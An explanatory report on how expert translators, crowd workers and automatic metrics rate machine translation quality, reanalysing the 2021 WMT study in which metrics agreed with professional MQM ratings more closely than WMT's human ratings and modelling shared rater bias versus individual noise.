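# Expert and Non-Expert Annotation of Text Quality, and When Automatic Metrics Outperform Crowd Annotators

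## What annotators and automatic metrics measure

Researchers who build programs that translate, summarise or answer questions need to measure the quality of the text those programs produce. Some ask experts to rate it. Many ask people without special training, who cost less. Nearly all also compute an automatic metric, a quality score that a program assigns without a human reading the text. In several studies, the metric agreed with the experts more closely than the untrained raters did, even though researchers usually trust experts most, untrained raters second, and metrics only as a rough substitute for people.

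Most of the evidence comes from machine translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared translation systems every year since 2006 and collected human ratings of their output. This section uses an example throughout from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). A program translates the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano", which means "We don't speak Italian", as "I don't speak Spanish!" Lavie and colleagues give this translation 25 out of 100, but a reader who knows no Italian and has no correct version to compare it with would find nothing wrong, because the English is fluent.

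### Experts and non-experts

In this report, an expert annotator is someone with professional training in the task, such as a translator judging translations or a clinician judging medical advice. Non-experts lack this training. They include crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

Studies define "expert" differently. In *Fast, Cheap, and Creative* (Callison-Burch, 2009), the experts were computational linguists who developed translation systems, few of whom a translation agency would consider experts. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used professional translators. Studies of stories and summaries have often used teachers, graduate students or trained assistants as experts.

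For years WMT drew its raters from the teams competing in it. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues point out in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* that these researchers slightly favoured their own systems, even though they could not see which system had produced each translation. WMT added crowd workers in 2012 and 2013, then went back to researchers in 2014 because agreement between raters had fallen so low for some languages. A claim that non-experts "match the experts" therefore means little unless the reader knows who made the expert judgements used as the standard.

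### What raters do

Direct Assessment (DA) asks for a single score from 0 to 100. Graham and colleagues designed their version for crowd workers who know only the target language. Workers see a reference (a human-written translation) in gray and the machine's version in black, and move an unnumbered slider to show how much they agree with the statement "The black text adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text." Some people score harshly and others use only the middle of the scale, so the researchers subtract each worker's mean and divide by that worker's standard deviation. They also plant damaged copies of translations and discard the work of anyone who does not reliably score the damaged copies lower. In the Spanish-to-English test of meaning, only 192 of 543 batches came from workers who passed this check.

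With the Scalar Quality Metric (SQM), a rater gives a translation a whole number from 0 to 6, guided by descriptions of the scores. A 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, a 4 means most of the meaning is preserved, a 2 means some of it is preserved, and a 0 means the translation is nonsense. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, raters saw the source text and could scroll through the rest of the document.

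Raters using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) mark individual errors instead of giving an overall score. They highlight each error and give it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. A formula then adds up penalties, with a major error generally weighted five times as heavily as a minor one. In the running example, a rater would probably mark "I" and "Spanish" as major mistranslations and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error. A DA rater might dislike the translation just as much but would record only a number, so nobody could tell later whether the rater had noticed the wrong pronoun.

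MQM is expensive because it needs trained people. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a compromise, a protocol of the same name in which raters mark errors and their severity but don't categorize the errors, then give a score from 0 to 100. It found this 32% faster than MQM. The data that WMT (2026) lists for training metrics shifts from rankings of competing translations (2008 to 2015) to DA (2016 to 2022), MQM (2020 to 2024), and error-span scores (2025). The 2026 contest uses a variant that shows annotators three systems' translations at once.

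### What metrics compute

The oldest family of metrics in common use measures overlap with a reference. BLEU computes the share of a translation's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference, and penalises translations that are too short. ChrF does much the same with sequences of characters, so it penalises differences in word endings less.

In the running example, this weakness gives the wrong translation a higher score than the correct one, both for shared words and for shared word pairs. Against the reference "We don't speak Italian", the wrong translation "I don't speak Spanish" shares two of its four words and one of its three word pairs. The clumsy but correct "Italian is not a language we speak" shares three of its seven words and none of its word pairs.

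Learned metrics are neural networks trained on past human scores to predict the score a human would give. COMET-22 takes the source, the translation and a reference, and outputs one number. The related metric CometKiwi doesn't use a reference. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan et al., 2025) describes the input to MetricX-25 as a short text that names the two languages and gives the source, the reference if there is one, and the translation. The last line states whether the score should follow the MQM or the error-span scale. Because learned metrics compare learned representations rather than strings of letters, they have at least a chance of scoring a clumsy but correct sentence higher than an incorrect one.

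An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, compare or label texts. It may not be specially trained for this. Lavie and colleagues gave 12 general-purpose models the same prompt template and used the numbers they returned as metric scores. An LLM judge can also list errors or explain its verdict, which a metric that outputs only a number cannot do.

### Measuring agreement

These scores exist at two levels. A segment-level score belongs to one piece of text, traditionally a sentence and in recent WMT data often a paragraph. A system-level score belongs to a whole translation program and is usually the average over its segments, though BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set. Averaging cancels much of the random error, so a rater or metric can be poor on single sentences and still rank systems correctly. The better of two metrics at one level can also be the worse at the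 other. In the 2025 results of Lavie and colleagues, for languages with references, GPT-4.1 beat chrF at ranking systems, with a pairwise accuracy of 0.85 against 0.79, but lost at ranking translations of the same segment, 0.49 against 0.55.

Measuring how well a metric or rater agrees with the expert standard is called meta-evaluation, and the choice of statistic matters to it. Pearson's correlation measures how close two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line:

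$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1. Kendall's tau ignores the size of the scores and looks only at order. Take every pair of systems, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs they put in opposite orders ($D$), and, if there are no ties, compute

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Suppose experts rank four systems A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a metric ranks them B, A, C, D. Four systems make six pairs. The rankings agree on five pairs and disagree only on A and B, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

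If the experts score four systems 82, 81, 80 and 40, and the metric scores them 80, 81, 82 and 40, the metric reverses the order of the three good systems. Three pairs agree and three disagree, so Kendall's tau is 0. Pearson's correlation is still above 0.99, because the fourth system's scores are so far below the others. Freitag and colleagues preferred tau for their system-level comparisons partly because they had few systems to rank and partly because people mostly use metrics to rank systems.

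Labels and categories call for a different kind of statistic, since two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. If two raters each call 80% of translations acceptable, chance alone gives 68% agreement, so an observed agreement of 74% yields a kappa of only 0.19. Graham and colleagues collected the kappa values that WMT reported for agreement between its raters from 2011 to 2014, which lie between 0.26 and 0.40. Raters who saw the same item twice agreed with themselves only somewhat better, at 0.41 to 0.58.

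Kappa counts a small disagreement on a rating scale as heavily as a large one. Krippendorff's alpha, defined as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, can give large disagreements more weight. It can also be used with more than two raters and with missing ratings.

### How the crowd became the usual judge

Price was the main reason, and early results also looked very good. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) gave Mechanical Turk workers five labelling tasks for which expert labels already existed: rating the emotions in headlines, rating the similarity of word pairs, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, ordering events in time, and choosing the right sense of the word "president". They collected ten labels per item, a total of 21,690, for $25.82.

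The study is best remembered for finding that, overall, the average of four non-experts' labels on the headline task correlated with expert labels as well as a single expert's did. Six experts had scored each headline for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was. Snow and colleagues measured how well one expert correlated with the average of the other five, then averaged the labels of more and more non-experts until the average correlated with the experts equally well. The number needed varied widely by emotion. Anger, disgust and sadness took two non-experts, joy took seven and surprise nine, and for fear even ten fell short of a single expert.

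Other tasks also went well. The majority vote on "president" differed from the expert label in only one of 177 cases, and in that case the expert label was wrong. But none of the five tasks involved judging the quality of a text. Most competent speakers can tell that a headline is sad, but it is harder to tell whether a translation has lost a nuance of its source, especially for someone who cannot read the source.

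A year later, Callison-Burch applied the method to machine translation. He recreated a set of judgements from WMT's 2008 German-to-English contest, which had 11 entrants. Each screen showed the source, a reference and five machine translations to rank, with ties allowed. Five workers completed each of 200 screens, for a total of $9.75. When choosing between pairs of translations, a single worker agreed with the experts 41% of the time. Combining five workers' votes equally raised agreement to 53%. Agreement rose to 58%, the rate at which experts agreed with each other, when Callison-Burch gave more weight to workers who agreed with the experts on their first ten judgements, or to workers who agreed with the other workers.

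A pair has three possible outcomes, so guessing alone would score 33%. Corrected for chance as kappa does, the single worker's 41% becomes about 0.12 and the experts' own 58% only 0.37. The crowd had therefore matched experts whose own agreement was fairly low. Weighting the workers also mattered, because the most prolific one performed barely above chance and seems to have clicked at random.

At system level, the crowd's ranking correlated with the experts' about as well as one part of the expert judgements did with the rest, around 0.78, and far better than BLEU's ranking did. BLEU had only one reference per sentence, and Callison-Burch expected it to do better with more. However, this 2009 comparison used the metrics and translation systems of its day, and its experts were system developers. Freitag and colleagues remark that ratings by inexperienced people can carry a useful signal while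 translations are poor, but that noise or bias may obscure it as translations improve.

Crowd annotation spread quickly. *Creating Speech and Language Data With Amazon's Mechanical Turk* (Callison-Burch and Dredze, 2010) surveys a workshop where 24 researchers took on the task of creating language data with $100. Graham and colleagues later estimated that a statistically sound crowd evaluation costs about $40 per system for one language direction and one aspect of quality. Their rankings for Spanish and English were in line with those of the original WMT judges. By 2020 WMT was using crowd workers for translations into English.

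Researchers used those ratings not only to rank translation systems but also to evaluate metrics and as much of the data for building them. Juraska and colleagues note that the DA scores from WMT come mostly from non-experts and cover nearly 50 language pairs, while MQM scores from professional translators exist for only a few. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-rate output from the 2020 contest, the order of the systems changed substantially.

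When crowd ratings disagree with expert ratings, a metric's agreement with the crowd may be very weak evidence that it agrees with the experts. If the metric correlates with the crowd at $a$, and the crowd correlates with the experts at $b$, the metric's correlation with the experts can lie anywhere within $ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$. For $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, that range runs from −0.12 to 0.92.

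## The 2021 translation study in which metrics beat crowd ratings

The claim that automatic metrics can outdo non-expert raters comes mainly from a study by Freitag and colleagues, who had professional translators re-rate part of the 2020 WMT contest. They used the professionals' MQM annotations as the expert standard for judging WMT's own human ratings, a new set of crowd ratings, professional ratings on the simpler SQM scale, and the metrics entered in that year's contest. Almost every metric came closer to the professionals' ranking of the translation systems than WMT's human ratings did. The published scores support this, but they also show that crowd workers did better than the average metric in one of the two language directions.

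### The design

Freitag and colleagues used news text, with 1,418 English segments translated into German and 2,000 Chinese segments translated into English. They chose ten complete translations for each direction. The German set had seven machine translations and three human ones, and the English set had eight machine translations and two human ones. For one of the human German translations, labelled Human-P, linguists paraphrased an existing translation as heavily as they could, changing both vocabulary and sentence structure.

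| Ratings | English–German raters | Chinese–English raters | Ratings per segment (German / Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, 0 to 100 | 115 researchers and translators | 219 crowd workers | 0.47 / 0.86 |
| Crowd SQM, 0 to 6 | 276 crowd workers | 70 crowd workers | 3 / 1 |
| Professional SQM, 0 to 6 | 6 translators | 6 translators | 3 / 3 |
| MQM | 6 translators | 6 translators | 3 / 3 |

Different translators gave the SQM and MQM ratings. The researchers rotated documents through all 20 groups of three that six translators can form. Each translator rated all ten versions of every document they received, in random order and without knowing where each version came from.

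This arrangement protects the ranking from differences in strictness, which were large. The harshest Chinese–English translator gave an average penalty of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50, but each applied the same strictness to all ten versions. WMT's ratings were not balanced in this way, because its raters scored only some of the documents for each system, and different documents for different systems.

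In this study, hiring a crowd to give simple SQM scores cost about as much as hiring professional translators to do it, while MQM cost three times as much as either.

### From marked errors to a score

An MQM rater marks at most five errors in a segment, choosing the worst if there are more. The penalty is 5 points for a major error and 1 point for a minor one. Minor punctuation errors have a penalty of only 0.1, since they are common, easy to fix automatically and harmless to the meaning. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma", counts as major. If the rater can't pick out separate errors because a segment is too garbled, they mark the whole segment as a "non-translation", with a penalty of 25 points, the same as five major errors. Raters can also note matters of taste, which have no penalty.

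Suppose a translation contains one major mistranslation, one awkward phrase that counts as minor, and one misplaced quotation mark. Its penalty is

$$5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1$$

"I don't speak Spanish!" from the previous section would get 5 + 5 + 0.1 = 10.1. A segment's final score is the mean over its three raters, and lower is better. If the other two raters gave the first translation 5 and 1, its final score would be about 4.0.

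Freitag and colleagues also tested other weights. To compare them, they redrew the test set 10,000 times by sampling segments with replacement, and counted how often the systems ranked in exactly the same order as in the full data. With the weights above, the order matched 39% of the time for English–German and 28% for Chinese–English. Weights of 10 for major errors and 0.5 for minor punctuation raised the figure to 43% for English–German but lowered it to 19% for Chinese–English.

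So even with three professional ratings of every segment, a different sample of news would usually have changed the order of some systems. The researchers also preferred weights whose ranking matched the one from professional SQM, and the close agreement between those two protocols partly results from that choice.

Asking raters to mark errors made them more consistent. The researchers grouped MQM scores into seven bins to match the seven SQM levels. Average agreement between pairs of translators was 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese with MQM, compared with 0.30 and 0.17 with professional SQM.

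### How the rankings differed

The tables give each translation's rank under the four sets of ratings, with its MQM penalty in the last column.

| English–German | WMT | Crowd SQM | Professional SQM | MQM | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
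| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2.35 |
| VolcTrans | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |

| Chinese–English | WMT | Crowd SQM | Professional SQM | MQM | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Human-B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5.03 |
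| WeChat | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5.13 |
| Tencent | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.19 |
| OPPO | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5.20 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.34 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 5.41 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.85 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's raters ranked the Chinese–English human translation last of the nine they scored, and the German paraphrase last of ten. Freitag and colleagues interpret the paraphrase's low rank as a sign that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. But WMT's English–German raters were mostly not crowd workers, and the actual crowd workers ranked it fifth.

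Crowd workers also used much less of the scale. For English–German, the average ratings they gave each system ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' averages on the same scale ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The second-best human translation and the best machine translation were almost a full point apart in the professionals' ratings, but 0.09 apart in the crowd's.

MQM also identifies the errors behind the professionals' judgments. Counting only major errors, or only accuracy errors, gives almost the same ranking as the full score. Machine translations into German received 2.9 times as many penalty points as the two ordinary human translations, and machine translations into English received 1.5 times as many.

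### How the metrics compared

Freitag and colleagues then computed Kendall's tau between the MQM ranking of the machine systems and the ranking produced by each metric from the 2020 contest. The average was 0.637 for English–German and 0.443 for Chinese–English. Against WMT's human ratings, the same metrics averaged 0.436 and 0.309, so their rankings were closer to the professionals' than to those from the ratings WMT had been using to evaluate the metrics.

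The study's abstract credits the result to metrics based on pre-trained embeddings, such as COMET, but the averages don't clearly separate these from older metrics. Five simple baselines, including BLEU and chrF, averaged 0.676 in English–German, slightly above the average for all metrics. In Chinese–English they averaged 0.343, somewhat below the average for all metrics in that language pair.

These results are for whole systems. On single segments, the metrics' average tau with MQM was only 0.228 for German and 0.298 for Chinese, while professional SQM reached about 0.5. In *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022) selected the ten metrics that did best on single segments of the same data and described their correlations as generally poor. The Pearson correlations ranged from 0.279 to 0.410 for German and from 0.425 to 0.465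 for Chinese. Using only the translation's length as a score gave correlations of 0.223 for German and 0.439 for Chinese, and the Chinese–English figure was higher than those of three of the ten metrics.

### Counting the pairs

The figures in the rest of this part show how well each group of human raters ranked the machine systems. They are calculations from the published tables, not numbers that Freitag and colleagues report. Where two rounded scores are equal, the calculation follows the published ranks.

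English–German has seven machine systems and therefore 21 pairs. From best to worst, MQM gives Tohoku, OPPO, eTranslation, Tencent, VolcTrans, Online-B, Online-A. WMT's ratings give OPPO, Tohoku, Online-B, Tencent, VolcTrans, Online-A, eTranslation. The two orders disagree on seven pairs:

- Tohoku and OPPO
- eTranslation and each of the four systems that MQM places below it
- Online-B and both Tencent and VolcTrans

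They agree on the other 14, so

$$\tau = \frac{14 - 7}{21} \approx 0.33$$

The crowd workers who used SQM disagreed with MQM on only two pairs, placing Tencent above both OPPO and eTranslation. Their tau is (19 − 2)/21, or about 0.81.

The eight Chinese–English machine systems form 28 pairs. WMT's ratings rank 18 pairs correctly and 10 incorrectly, for a tau of about 0.29. Crowd SQM ranks 16 correctly and 12 incorrectly, for a tau of about 0.14. Converting the metrics' average tau back into pairs makes all the groups directly comparable.

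| Ranking | English–German: pairs right of 21 | Tau | Chinese–English: pairs right of 28 | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT ratings | 14 | 0.33 | 18 | 0.29 |
| Crowd SQM | 19 | 0.81 | 16 | 0.14 |
| Average metric | about 17 | 0.64 | about 20 | 0.44 |
| Professional SQM | 20 | 0.90 | 27, with one tie | 0.96 |

The average metric thus leads WMT's raters by about three pairs of systems in one translation direction and two in the other. In Chinese–English, the simple baselines lead the raters by less than one pair.

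The crowd also did worse in Chinese–English than in English–German. In English–German, its ranking came close to the professionals' and beat the average metric. It tied with chrF, one of the better metrics, whose tau is given as 0.8 but must be 0.81, like the crowd's, because no other value is possible with seven systems and no ties. In Chinese–English, the crowd correctly put DiDi and Online-B at the bottom but nearly reversed the order of the other six systems, getting only 3 of their 15 pairs right. Its average ratings for those six were within 0.12 points of each other, so even very small rating errors would be enough to change their order.

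WMT's results also depend heavily on whether the scores are standardised for each rater. The 0.33 and 0.29 come from scores that WMT standardised this way. The raw averages give 0.14 for English–German and −0.36 for Chinese–English.

### Who the raters were and what they saw

"Metrics beat crowd workers" is a poor summary of the English–German result because at least some of the WMT raters were not crowd workers. Freitag and colleagues list them as researchers and translators. *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Mathur, Wei and colleagues, 2020) describes the raters for translations out of English as a mix of crowd workers and researchers, possibly with some professionals. On either description, they were more qualified than the crowd workers who used SQM, but they agreed with the professionals far less than those crowd workers did.

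The Chinese–English raters were crowd workers who saw only an English reference, while the professionals worked from the Chinese source. Without the source, raters cannot tell when a translation differs from the reference but is faithful to the Chinese, or when it shares a mistake with the reference. The crowd workers who used SQM did see the source and did no better, so the missing source cannot be the whole explanation.

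That makes SQM the fairest test of the raters themselves, since crowd workers and professionals used the same scale and the same display. In Chinese–English the difference was enormous, 0.14 against 0.96. In English–German it was small, 0.81 against 0.90. The amount of rating may account for some of this contrast, because the crowd gave three ratings per German segment and only one per Chinese segment. (The preprint by Freitag and colleagues lists one rating for both.)

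Mathur and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that changed only the raters. They hired ten professional linguists to score three English–German translations with the same 0-to-100 form that WMT's raters had used, again with the source in view. WMT's raters had ranked the human translation below both machine systems, OPPO and Tohoku. The linguists ranked it first, with 84.1 points against 74.7 for Tohoku and 73.7 for OPPO. Training therefore greatly changed how raters judged the human translation.

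The same experiment is much weaker evidence about which machine system was better. WMT's standardised scores had put OPPO ahead, while the linguists and most metrics put Tohoku ahead, but the linguists' two averages were only a point apart, and WMT's raw scores had also put Tohoku ahead. For German to English, WMT had ranked OPPO higher, but every metric ranked the other system higher, as did the linguists, by 81.7 to 81.0. There the linguists worked from the source and the original raters from a reference, so both the protocol and the raters changed. Mathur and colleagues also picked these systems because their metric scores and human ratings conflicted, so the cases show that metrics can expose bad ratings but not how often they do.

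### How many ratings a ranking needs

WMT's raters also gave far fewer ratings than the professionals. Multiplying ratings per segment by the number of segments gives about 670 WMT ratings per English–German system and 1,720 per Chinese–English system, compared with 4,254 and 6,000 in the professionals' MQM data.

In their preprint, Freitag and colleagues estimated how many MQM ratings it takes to rank systems reliably. They simulated smaller rating projects from their MQM data and looked for the size at which the simulated ranking's expected tau with the full-data ranking was at least 0.9. This took 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

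WMT collected fewer than that in both directions. With the same number of ratings, professional translators would probably also have fallen short of 0.9, though not necessarily as low as 0.3. The comparison between metrics and WMT's raters therefore doesn't separate the effect of the raters' lack of training from the effect of having few ratings. Metrics don't have this shortage because they score every segment of every system.

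The simulated projects were also better organised than WMT's. They used one rating per segment, three consecutive sentences from each document, and the same sentences for every system. When the number of ratings was fixed at 900, rating three sentences from each of many documents ranked the systems more accurately than rating longer passages from fewer documents. Machine systems tend to translate the same documents badly, so a system that happens to be rated on hard documents looks worse than it is. Comparing all systems on the same text removes that problem, and using the same raters for all of them helps further.

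Both numbers probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because the simulation drew its ratings from the same six translators whose full data served as the correct answer. It did not test how far a different panel would have agreed with them.

### Too few systems for firm conclusions

With only seven or eight systems, a fairly high tau can easily arise by chance. About 19% of random orderings of seven systems would match MQM at least as well as WMT's English–German ratings did, and the corresponding figure for Chinese–English is about 20%. To be significant at the 5% level, tau must reach about 0.71 with seven systems and 0.64 with eight (both by exact calculation, without ties). Crowd SQM reaches this threshold for English–German, but the average metric doesn't reach it for either language pair.

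Freitag and colleagues also report p-values that show the same weakness. For the metrics' tau with MQM, the average p-value was 0.10 for English–German and 0.23 for Chinese–English. Pearson's correlation averaged 0.883 for English–German (average p-value 0.02) but 0.551 for Chinese–English (0.21).

Almost all the metrics beat WMT's ratings, but this is less reassuring than it would be if the metrics were independent of each other, which they are far from being. Mathur and colleagues found that for many language pairs the reference-based metrics fall into two clusters, one of learned metrics and one of metrics that compare words or characters, with similar scores inside each. Every metric was also tested on the same few systems and compared with the same WMT ranking. If that ranking was unusually poor by chance, all the metrics would have beaten it.

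### Adding the human translations

The averages of 0.637 and 0.443 cover machine translations only. When Freitag and colleagues included human translations in the ranking, the metrics' average tau with MQM fell to 0.123 for English–German and 0.159 for Chinese–English.

The average metric misordered most of the pairs that included a human translation. Two human translations joined the seven German machine systems, and one joined the eight Chinese–English systems, which makes 36 pairs in each direction. For German, a tau of 0.123 means about 20 correct pairs. About 17 of those were pairs of machine systems, so the average metric got only about 3 of the 15 new pairs right. In Chinese–English it got fewer than one of the eight new pairs right, so it ranked the human translation below nearly every machine system.

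This happens because most of these metrics score a translation by its similarity to a reference. The reference is one person's wording, and another good translator will often choose different words, whereas machine systems tend to use simpler, more predictable ones. The problem was worst for metrics that compare words or characters. Mathur and colleagues report that these metrics ranked around ten machine systems above each of the two standard German human translations, while a few learned metrics ranked both human translations above all the machine systems.

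The metrics did better when the paraphrase served as the reference. All but one of the reference-based metrics then scored both standard human translations above all the machines. COMET-QE, a learned metric that needs no reference, also scored them higher. The poor average therefore reflects the usual choice of reference as well as the metrics, but most researchers in 2020 had the usual kind of reference.

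Including human translations also changes how the metrics compare with human raters. In English–German, WMT's ratings have a tau of 0.22 with MQM, slightly better than the average metric, and crowd SQM does far better at 0.78. In Chinese–English, all three correlate weakly with MQM, but the average metric is still ahead of WMT's ratings (0.00) and crowd SQM (0.06). The taus for the human ratings were calculated from the published tables, using the same sets of outputs as for the metrics.

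### The follow-up in 2021

The organisers of the metrics contest acted on the finding within months, making MQM the official standard and Direct Assessment a secondary evaluation. In WMT's *Shared Task* (2021), the call for entries to that year's contest, they cite the low correlation between WMT's ratings and expert ratings as their reason for adopting MQM.

In *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021) then repeated the comparison on new material. For English–German and Chinese–English, they used 23 professional translators and the same error weights, with 17 outputs for the first direction and 15 for the second. They also added English–Russian, which a single annotator rated under a slightly different scheme. Most metrics again correlated better with MQM than WMT's Direct Assessment scores did. Those scores again placed human translations below many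 machine systems in the two original directions. Because there were few systems, the researchers pooled the system pairs from all three language directions when ranking the metrics.

The researchers also had the translators rate TED talks, where agreement between annotators was relatively low. On the Chinese–English talks, one of the two English references ranked last of 15 under MQM, with a penalty of 5.52, while the other ranked first with 0.42. Volunteers had translated the Chinese source text from English talks, and the researchers report problems with the translation quality in this part of the test. An English version could therefore be penalized for departing from a faulty Chinese text.

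## Why non-expert ratings depart from expert ones

Non-experts can disagree with professionals because each of them makes careless or idiosyncratic mistakes, which mostly cancel out when researchers average many ratings. They can also disagree because most of them make the same mistake on the same text, which averaging doesn't remove. The WMT ratings from 2020 probably suffered from both problems. A simple model shows how much each one matters.

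### A model of rating error

Suppose that every rating has three parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{quality} + \text{shared bias} + \text{individual noise}$$

Shared bias is the error that a whole group of raters makes on a given text, for example by overrating a fluent mistranslation. Individual noise differs from rater to rater. If the three parts are independent, quality has variance 1, shared bias has variance $b$ and noise has variance $n$, then averaging $k$ raters divides the noise variance by $k$ and leaves the rest alone. The average correlates with true quality at

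$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + b + n/k}}$$

The table uses $n = 4$, which is only an illustration.

| Raters averaged | No shared bias ($b = 0$) | Shared bias ($b = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Without shared bias, enough poor raters make a good panel. With $b = 1$, no number of raters gets the correlation above 0.71.

Bias does this damage only when it varies between texts, because a crowd that scores everything ten points too high still produces the same ranking. Failing to see some errors has the same effect as varying bias. If half of the variation in quality comes from errors that a group cannot see, and those errors are unrelated to the visible ones, the correlation between the group's average and true quality also cannot rise above 0.71. When researchers rank whole systems, averaging over hundreds of segments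 removes bias that varies at random between segments, but not a preference for literal wording, which would favour the same systems throughout.

Shared bias also makes raters agree more. Ratings from two people in the same group correlate at $(1+b)/(1+b+n)$, which is 0.20 without the bias and 0.33 with it. The average ratings of two panels of 20 biased raters would correlate at 0.91, though each panel's average would correlate with quality at only 0.67. So neither high agreement nor a successful repeat of the study shows that a crowd's ratings are right.

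The same model explains how a crowd can agree with the average of several experts more closely than two experts agree with each other. Suppose experts have no shared bias and a noise variance of 1. Two experts then correlate at 0.50, while the average of five experts correlates with quality at 0.91. The average of five biased non-experts correlates with quality at 0.60, and therefore with the expert average at 0.60 × 0.91, or 0.55. This is higher than the correlation between two experts, even though a single expert is a better judge than the crowd, correlating with quality at 0.71. A fair comparison would use the correlation between one expert and the average of five others, which is 0.65. Snow and colleagues made that comparison with their headline ratings, but people often take a crowd's or a metric's correlation with an expert average and compare it to the lower agreement between pairs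 of experts.

### Errors that non-experts miss

Using ratings from bilingual crowd workers, Microsoft researchers reported in 2018 that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had other raters rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of the same texts. Two were professional translators, and the other three were language-processing researchers who were native Chinese speakers with advanced English and no translation qualifications.

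The table gives their results for the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese. The scores come from TrueSkill, which converts pairwise wins and losses into a scale.

| | Professionals | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google | −3.46 | −2.27 |

The professionals rated the human translation 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's. The non-experts rated it 0.38 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. That gap was only 37% as wide as the professionals', while the non-experts' gap between Microsoft and Google was 69% as wide. Noise alone would shrink both gaps by roughly the same proportion. This pattern is consistent with non-experts noticing gross errors but missing subtle ones, although five raters are too few to confirm this.

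The professionals also agreed with each other more than the non-experts did, with a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130. Those figures cover only the first 18 documents, because one non-expert stopped there. The difference was smaller across all 49 documents, where kappa was 0.265 for the two professionals and 0.196 for the two remaining non-experts.

One of the texts announced an event about the history of a library. The human translation left out the words for "history" and "downtown" and turned "viewers" into "participants". Both professionals ranked it below Microsoft's version, while two of the three non-experts called the two equally good. Here the non-experts overrated a human translation, so their shared problem was missing errors, whether a person or a machine had made them. Toral and colleagues connect this to an earlier comparison covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine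 translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little when they had the chance.

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, report the same rater comparison, so their paper does not independently confirm it. They do add evidence that the translations differed in quality. A bilingual co-author checked both translations of 150 sentences without knowing which was which, and found at least one error in 81 of the human translations and 118 of Microsoft's.

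### Sentences without their context

Professionals can also miss the same problems if the task hides them. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, recruited professional translators to compare the same human translation with Microsoft's output. Some raters judged meaning against the Chinese source, while others judged fluency from the English alone. Each rated both isolated sentences and whole news articles.

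| Judgement | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning | Document | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Document | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Raters preferred the human translation by a statistically significant margin in every case except when they judged the meaning of single sentences. In one article, Microsoft's system called an event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the second. A rater who sees only the second sentence, without the source text, has little reason to suspect that the name is wrong.

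The sentence results come from only two raters per question, because the researchers excluded two others who had seen some of the sentences in full documents. Adding the excluded ratings of meaning would give 179 votes for the machine and 184 for the human, which still shows no clear preference.

Pooling raters' votes cannot add information that none of them had, and the results matched the model's predictions. Pooling widened the human translation's lead in the three conditions where raters already preferred it. When raters judged meaning one sentence at a time, it mostly produced more ties, with 38% of the pooled judgments favoring the machine translation and 31% the human one.

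### A preference for literal wording

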